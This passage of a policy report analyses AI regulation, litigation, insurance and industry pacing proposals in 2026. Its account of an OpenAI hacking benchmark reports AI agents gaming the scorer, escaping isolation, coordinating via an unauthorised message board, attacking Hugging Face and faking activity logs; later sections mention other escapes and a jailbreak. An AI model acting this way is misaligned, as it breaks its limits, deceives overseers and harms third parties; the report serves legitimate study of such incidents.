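Arnold and Llerena examined whether the Hugging Face attack would count as a "critical safety incident" under the reporting rules of the three state laws, which all define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

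The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, but the test wasn't designed to make them attack a real company. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR later reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

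The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the disclosure rules, but OpenAI published the news itself. Such voluntary disclosure puts an honest company at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena note, the company attracts more scrutiny than a rival that says less. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but within about a month of the attack they asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request is consistent with the theory that a company will accept a duty that also binds its rivals, though OpenAI also had a reputation to repair at the time.

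Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a law with a general duty of care would not have depended on whether the agents' behaviour counted as deception.

### Audits and minimum standards

An audit can show whether a company follows its written commitments, but judging whether those commitments are good enough requires a minimum standard. SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected its enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and the accusations against OpenAI did come from a watchdog reading public documents.

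Illinois will add an audit. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary says that under the bill, an auditor will check whether the developer follows its own framework. That should help most with promises that outsiders cannot check, such as how a company monitors its models during internal tests. Noticing OpenAI's missing tiers did not require an audit, and an audit does nothing about a vague promise to test "appropriately". Audits could even encourage vagueness, because a company that expects an inspection has more reason to avoid exact commitments. Outside certification under Responsible Care had disappointing results, which is a reason for caution about audits.

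Under a minimum standard, developers would gain much less by promising less than their rivals, since each would have to meet the standard regardless of its own framework. The European Act sets such a standard in general terms. A company with a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission can test the model and order changes if the company's measures are too weak. New York's original bill would have let the state act against a developer that released an unreasonably dangerous model, even if the developer's framework allowed the release.

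General standards such as "reasonable" safeguards and adequate "mitigation" become precise only after a regulator or court has applied them, which may take years. More exact rules are easier to enforce but soon go out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a federal agency set the standards, drawing on the best practices in companies' frameworks, and update them as the technology develops. The agency would need staff who understand frontier models at least as well as the companies do.

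### Reasons not to turn codes into law

One objection is that lawmakers do not yet know which precautions work. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a law passed too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one passed too late may leave people exposed to serious dangers. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, since companies disclose what they do and government bodies can then check it. Some of the people behind the guide have since joined AI developers. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the California study that proposed this approach and now works at Anthropic.

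*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also prefers SB 53 to SB 1047, which it calls heavy-handed. These arguments support a modest law for now, but they give less reason to keep it modest once evidence arrives, as some did in the summer of 2026.

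The EU has already amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The duties on general-purpose models went ahead. The delay supports the view that the EU legislated before it was ready, but it also shows that lawmakers can correct a statute before it does much harm.

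Compliance can also be expensive. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warned that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses and impose heavy burdens. The revenue threshold spares smaller American companies most of the work, but a young company could train a very powerful model with investors' money before it earned much. In California, it would still have to publish basic information about the model and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover that company, but it would also cover small companies with little money for lawyers.

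The state laws conflict less than critics feared. They define an incident the same way, and a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's ordinary deadline. Most of the extra burden comes from Illinois's audits and the possibility of three fines for one mistake. The differences could become harder to manage if more states pass laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Michigan and Massachusetts among the states with bills based on published safety frameworks, and describes signs of a consensus around that approach.

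A more serious limitation is that some foreign developers can avoid these laws. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever it is based, and Illinois covers a developer if even part of its work on a frontier model takes place in the state. A company that wants these customers has a reason to comply. One that stays out of the market can ignore the law, and a regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets in its jurisdiction. If the laws slowed only the developers that sell in Europe and the United States, a rival elsewhere could gain from their restraint, just as a company that refuses to join a voluntary code can. The state laws have not yet caused much of this problem, because writing a framework takes a large developer very little time.

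### The fight over federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the outcome depends on the courts or Congress.

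In June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy recent and pending state laws, including the three described here, into federal law and then bar states from making their own. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plan would also strengthen the federal centre that tests AI models, and it appeared alongside the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Congress considered other bills that autumn, but in early December California's law remained in force and the New York and Illinois laws were still due to take effect in January.

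A federal law would reach every developer operating in the United States and end the differences between states. But if Congress adopted SB 53's approach and blocked stricter state laws, each company would still write its own rules and Illinois might lose its audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation says California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could easily update SB 53, whereas Congress can take years to change a law even when its members agree it is out of date. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which developers and incidents the law covers, and to give officials emergency powers. SB 53 gives officials no such powers, even when a company has found a catastrophic risk in a model it is already selling.

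## Enforcement under existing law: export controls, regulators, courts and insurers

California's SB 53 gives officials no emergency powers over a dangerous model, but in June 2026 the federal government took two models off the market without any AI safety law. It did so through export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. State attorneys general and a consumer protection agency have since used other existing laws against developers, and insurers could in principle add pressure.

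### A withdrawal under export controls

That June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that Section 3(c) says the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July.

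The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. An essay in the Harvard Law Review found this a strained basis for the ban, because a model's future answers do not exist yet and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access does not count as a release. The department could have tried to control the models themselves, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

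Two weeks later the government applied similar pressure to OpenAI. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models at first only to a few organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI added that it did not want such vetting to become the long-term norm. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had turned into compulsory approval before release. Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly block a licensing scheme with no statute behind it, but a court cannot strike down a request that a company accepts.

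The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

### Whether an unpredictable penalty makes developers careful

Developers in a race fear a withdrawal more than a $1 million fine because it takes away time, which they need most. But the threat gives them a reason to be careful only if being careful makes a withdrawal less likely.

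Suppose a withdrawal costs a developer 50 and a precaution costs 2. If the precaution cuts the chance of a withdrawal from 10 to 4 per cent, it saves the developer 3 on average and is worth taking. If officials act for reasons that have little to do with safety, the precaution might cut the chance only from 10 to 9 per cent, which saves 0.5. Doubling the number of withdrawals would raise the saving to 1, which is still less than the precaution costs.

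The June withdrawal looks closer to the second case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The decision apparently came after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Because the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, outsiders could not easily tell whether safety was the motive. A developer could conclude that it should build stronger safeguards, but it could equally conclude that it should stay in favour with the White House or make it harder for other companies to find and report jailbreaks.

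The withdrawal also applied to only one company, so its rivals could keep selling during the 19 days it lasted. A common rule would have delayed them all. RANE warned that such limits could also shift foreign sales to Chinese developers.

Still, discretion lets officials act within days on a danger that no legislator foresaw, whereas a developer may spend years arguing over the wording of a statute. The executive order also included plans for a government benchmark to measure when a model becomes dangerous. If officials published the threshold and applied it to everyone, developers would know what to avoid. Until then, they face what Axios' *AI+ Government* called a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules.

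### The break-in at Hugging Face

The courts became involved after an event that began on 7 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing experimental models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with each AI agent in its own closed environment. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

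Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test, according to Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood. They then spent days working together to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while Hugging Face thought they were trying to get the answers.

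According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test and break into another company. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and shut it down alone, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets.

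The damage was small, but OpenAI had neither noticed nor stopped the attack. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded an explanation, and Alabama opened an investigation. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. No law required the slowdown. It came after public embarrassment, during official questioning and before a stock-market listing, so it is hard to attribute to any one of these.

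### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct, such as polluting a river, that interferes with rights a whole community shares.

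The California Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the Attorney General, OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, tested them in an environment it knew was flawed, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, while assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control. OpenAI had also admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

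OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His reply does not address the charge that the company's earlier assurances were false, which is probably the more dangerous one for OpenAI.

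Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged violations and return money it obtained improperly. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a false statement as a separate violation. Counted that way, a million misled users would bring the maximum to $5 billion.

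The penalties could therefore be far larger for what OpenAI said than for what its agents did. That gives other developers a reason to tell the truth, but also to promise less. The nuisance claim does not discourage promises, because it depends on the danger a company creates, whether or not the company promised anything. But it is also the more uncertain claim. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted for use in homes. Four years later Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. Nobody knows whether a court will apply it to an AI test that went wrong.

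Even if California wins, the order will bind only OpenAI. Four non-profit groups have sued five developers at once to try to avoid this limitation. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, and seeks a court order rather than damages. An order against all five would be close to a common rule for the leading American companies, but it would not bind their foreign rivals.

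The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If that works, developers will have a reason to keep quiet about danger. Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they themselves lost money or property, because this law requires it of private parties who sue.

### Negligence and the industry's habits

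California's complaint does not claim negligence, the usual ground for suing someone over an accident. Florida claimed negligence when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June, along with misrepresentation, nuisance and strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes the ten counts). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot harmed children and gave dangerous advice, among other things.

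To win a negligence case, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant fails to take reasonable care if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. If a developer could spend $5 million to cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, it would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, so skipping the precaution would be negligent.

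Courts seldom have such figures, so an industry's common practice carries a lot of weight. After the break-in, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, restricting access to the internet and adding monitoring. If the other leading developers do the same, a developer that still runs hacking tests with a route to the internet will struggle to persuade a court that it acted reasonably, even if it never signed a code.

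The effect grows with the number of companies that take the precaution. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and a precaution costing $5 million a year would prevent it. If few rivals take the precaution, an injured party might win 20 per cent of the time, so skipping it costs the developer $2 million a year on average. If nearly all rivals take it, that chance might rise to 80 per cent, and skipping it costs $8 million. Each developer gains by taking the precaution if nearly all the others do, so liability can turn a collective-action problem into an assurance problem.

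But a developer that lowers its safeguards because a rival has done so, as OpenAI's competitor clause permits, helps to make weak safeguards normal and gives every careless company a better defence. OpenAI's remark that all the major laboratories face the same problem somewhat resembles this defence. Common practice is not a complete defence, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Most tugs had no such radios, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

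Even after an accident, the claimant must prove that a particular failure caused the harm, which may be difficult if the company holds the evidence. A lawsuit also comes too late to protect against the dangers that most worry frontier developers.

### Safety promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices before an accident happens. It considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for its ability to help make weapons, then skips the tests for one model, the false statement can be illegal even if no federal law required the tests.

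The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 the company accepted an order that forbade it to do so again. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The size of the penalty depended on the earlier order, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. A developer in a race might therefore gain a lot from one false promise before it faced a serious penalty.

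The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic disclosed the investigation in the papers for its share sale and said it could lead to significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have brought a case against either company.

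Deception law holds a company to its public claims only while it is making them. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it announced the change, so customers who read the new policy could not complain that the old one had misled them. It is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, and a promise about internal research may not matter enough to consumers for the FTC to act on it. The FTC can enforce a voluntary code in this limited way, but it cannot use deception law to make a company adopt one.

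### Limits of what a company can lose

Lawsuits deter a company only up to the value of its assets. A developer that could cause harm worth ten times its assets would go bankrupt before paying for all of it, so it takes at most a tenth of the harm into account. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose this developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing the harm, and a precaution costing 3 would halve that chance. The precaution saves the public 10 on average but saves the developer only 1 (one per cent of 100), so the developer skips it.

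This seldom matters for ordinary accidents at the largest companies. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and could have paid for a $1 billion accident many times over. But if a pandemic killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the harm would be $10 trillion, and even a company worth $1 trillion would be in the position of the developer in the example.

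Compulsory insurance can close part of the gap. In the table, the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, and the developer loses its own 100 if the harm exceeds the cover. The last column adds a race, in which taking the precaution also delays a release and costs the developer another 5.

| Insurance | What the precaution saves the developer | Worth taking at a cost of 3? | Worth taking at a cost of 8? |
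|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No | No |
| Covers 100, premium reflects the risk | 2 | No | No |
| Covers 300, premium reflects the risk | 4 | Yes | No |
| Covers 1,000, premium reflects the risk | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Covers 1,000, same premium for every developer | 0 | No | No |

With full cover, the precaution cuts the premium from 20 to 10, so the developer takes the precaution even in a race. But if the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it charges them all the same premium. Being careful then saves the developer nothing, so it has less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance. Economists call this loss of care moral hazard. The race also raises the amount of cover needed from just over 200 to just over 700.

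### When insurers make developers safer

Trout asks whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses can outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it less for safer work, make it bear part of each loss, refuse cover unless it meets a standard and refuse to pay if it broke the terms. Some also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But Trout notes that insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

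Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt third parties. When a product harms the people who buy it, customers already punish the seller, so an insurer adds less. But market pressure on AI developers may be too weak even when the harm falls on customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing businesses. The developer may spend too little on preventing everyday errors because it cannot charge those businesses for the full benefit. In the model, a minimum safety standard raised spending, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. The model does not cover catastrophes.

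Insurers may not be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that the harm from one could exceed what the whole insurance industry can underwrite, according to the non-profits' complaint. Companies selling shares list many remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is not a forecast. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover all of a smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has promised some parties compensation with no upper limit.

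Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to buy cover for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide it, preferably one that the developers own jointly, like the insurer that charges nuclear plants according to their safety grades. This would stop developers from shopping around for the laxest inspector. Trout would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would stay within the company. A broad requirement with low limits would be worse in Trout's view. In the example, a developer with cover of 100 still skips the precaution, even though everyone can see that it is insured.

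Setting the price is the hardest part. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and an insurer that estimated the developer's 2 per cent risk at 0.2 per cent would cut the premium by only 1 for a precaution that should cut it by 10. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, believes that insurers can price such risks and that insurance need not displace regulation, but does not expect the arrangement to arise without government intervention. Developers would have to pay heavily to take part, and any that stayed out would have lower costs in the race, so a law would have to require them all to join.

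## The 2026 proposals to slow down and the White House accord

AI developers spent much of 2026 asking for limits that would apply to all of them. In June, as Lawfare pointed out, Anthropic was publicly offering to halt work on its most lucrative products if its rivals verifiably did the same. But Anthropic had no way to make its rivals stop or to check that they had.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the same month, Amodei called for a law to regulate AI models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Anthropic had until then mainly supported disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53, because nobody knew which stricter rules would work, but Amodei now thought the risks were clear enough to go further. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control,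 and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, but only over those four dangers and with protections against political favouritism. Those protections were directly relevant to Anthropic, which the Commerce Department forced to withdraw two models that month.

The June plan put no limit on how fast a company could develop models that passed the tests. Amodei thought tougher measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but did not want to go further than the evidence supported.

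### Three steps, each needing more help

By September Amodei had changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

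He was also under pressure from his own staff. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned days earlier, saying that the people building these systems sincerely believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent.

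Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, while training continued. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's finding that delay reduces the danger depends on the same assumption.

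| Step | Who has to agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | One company and its evaluators | At work in Anthropic; OpenAI has promised to follow |
| Common safety standards and limits on speed in democratic countries | All the frontier developers there, with government help | A voluntary accord on controls, with no limit on speed |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Rival states | The United States and China are talking |

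Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, letting evaluators into the company. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. A company that lets them in gives up some secrecy and risks embarrassment, but it loses little time, so its rivals gain little.

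A developer cannot take the second step alone without falling behind, and developers that agree on a limit may break American antitrust law. The third step is harder, because a limit in democratic countries gives developers elsewhere a chance to get ahead, and no court can fine a state for cheating. Amodei ranked the possible agreements with other governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI improves itself. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. This is true if both sides slow down, but much less so if only one does.

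The first step is meant to make the other two possible by showing whether companies keep their word. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, objected that those supervisors have an effect only because serious penalties back them up (Karpf (2026), *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). METR cannot impose penalties, and Anthropic controls much of what METR may publish. Karpf's objection is decisive if developers face a prisoner's dilemma. But if they merely distrust each other, evaluators without any powers could still help, provided they can tell the other companies what they find.

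### Altman's reply and OpenAI's two pauses

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

OpenAI had already paused some of its own work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a second pause. From 20 September to 1 October, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central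 system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop without waiting for its rivals, but not that it would give up several months to reduce a danger that falls mainly on other people. Each pause lasted two weeks or less, so a rival could gain only a few days on OpenAI. Both also followed failures in OpenAI's own containment. Another escape could have brought the company more investigations and lawsuits, so it had a strong self-interested reason to repair its systems first.

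OpenAI's business also continued during the second pause. On 29 September, the company launched a range of products at its developer conference, including a new personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman made what looks like a larger sacrifice by delaying OpenAI's stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which would reduce the cost of waiting.

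### Why a joint slowdown can resemble a cartel

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts usually treat a deal between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose, and weigh the harms and benefits of most other agreements. A joint limit on the speed of development is close to a restriction on output. If five developers agreed to release a new model every twelve months instead of every six, customers would wait twice as long for a better product, while each developer would save money on research without losing business to the others. A cartel would want the same terms, even if these developers agreed to them out of sincere fear of a catastrophe.

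A concern for safety may be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. Regulators also have reason to be suspicious, because in 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing the controls, and the companies settled.

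Not all cooperation on safety carries this antitrust risk. Developers that warn each other about a new way around their safeguards don't restrict anyone's output. Common testing standards are harder to judge because they can delay a product or keep it off the market. An article in Lawfare argued that real and perceived legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

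Within a week of his essay, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case that month in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because competitors may lawfully reach the same decision separately, and praising a rival's essay does not commit a company to anything. Even a weak case can discourage talks, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and company lawyers may prefer that executives not discuss a slowdown with rivals at all.

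Opponents of an exemption suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington shows more leadership. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing information or agreeing on tests, but it would be much less reassuring to companies planning a joint pause, since private plaintiffs could still sue.

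Even a complete antitrust exemption would only permit an agreement, and a developer could still gain just as much by staying out of it. A statute that set the limit for everyone would prevent developers from opting out. It would also largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with each other. They can also lobby for the law together, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims.

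### The accord of 29 September

President Trump, who had resisted calls for a slowdown, preferred an agreement without a statute. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document he called "morally binding". Basu reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

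The accord goes further than the White House pledges of 2023 because it has outsiders check the companies. But it contains no penalty for a signatory that fails an audit. It also sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Deception law would be hard to apply to the accord because it is a single page of general promises.

These mild terms help explain why fierce competitors signed the same document. In Barrett's trade-off between strict terms and wide membership, the White House chose wide membership. Nvidia also sells the chips that other companies use to train their models, so a real limit on the speed of AI development could have reduced its sales.

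The participants disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought Sacks regarded the job as done. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves open whether more will follow.

### The bill that one senator blocked

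On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had introduced it five days earlier. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the bill would require AI companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them. The bill would have made the accord's voluntary measures a condition of selling a new model.

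Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had predicted that the attempt would probably fail, and one objection does not show how the other senators would have voted. On 1 October Warner promised to keep pushing, but he expected Congress to be away until after the elections of 3 November. As of early December, the bill does not appear to have passed.

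Senators from both parties had meanwhile been negotiating a broader law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, much as Amodei had proposed in June. The draft would also override state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the elections.

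The override was a problem for some of the people who most wanted a strict law. A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Its signatories, who included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

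The talks had stalled before anyone signed the accord, so it probably did not cause the stall. It may still make the talks harder to revive if enough senators share Sacks's view that the companies are already accepting responsibility.

### Which promises the companies have carried out

Anthropic has made the clearest progress. In a second essay, published in November, Amodei reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. But Anthropic had committed to this 17 days before the accord, so the accord can't be credited with it.

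OpenAI has strengthened its internal controls. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now uses safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and that a model must pass a review before moving from research to staff use and again before release. The accord describes controls like these, but OpenAI also had other reasons to adopt them, including the Hugging Face attack, the second escape in September and investigations by several states.

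It is less clear what Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have changed. If the signatories followed Wang and colleagues' advice to report publicly after six months, their reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei's November essay set out five elements for a law on frontier AI:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Models would undergo testing and auditing.
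3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better versions of itself.
5. The law would pace the frontier as a whole.

The first two develop his June plan, and the other three reflect his change of mind about speed. He still thought stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

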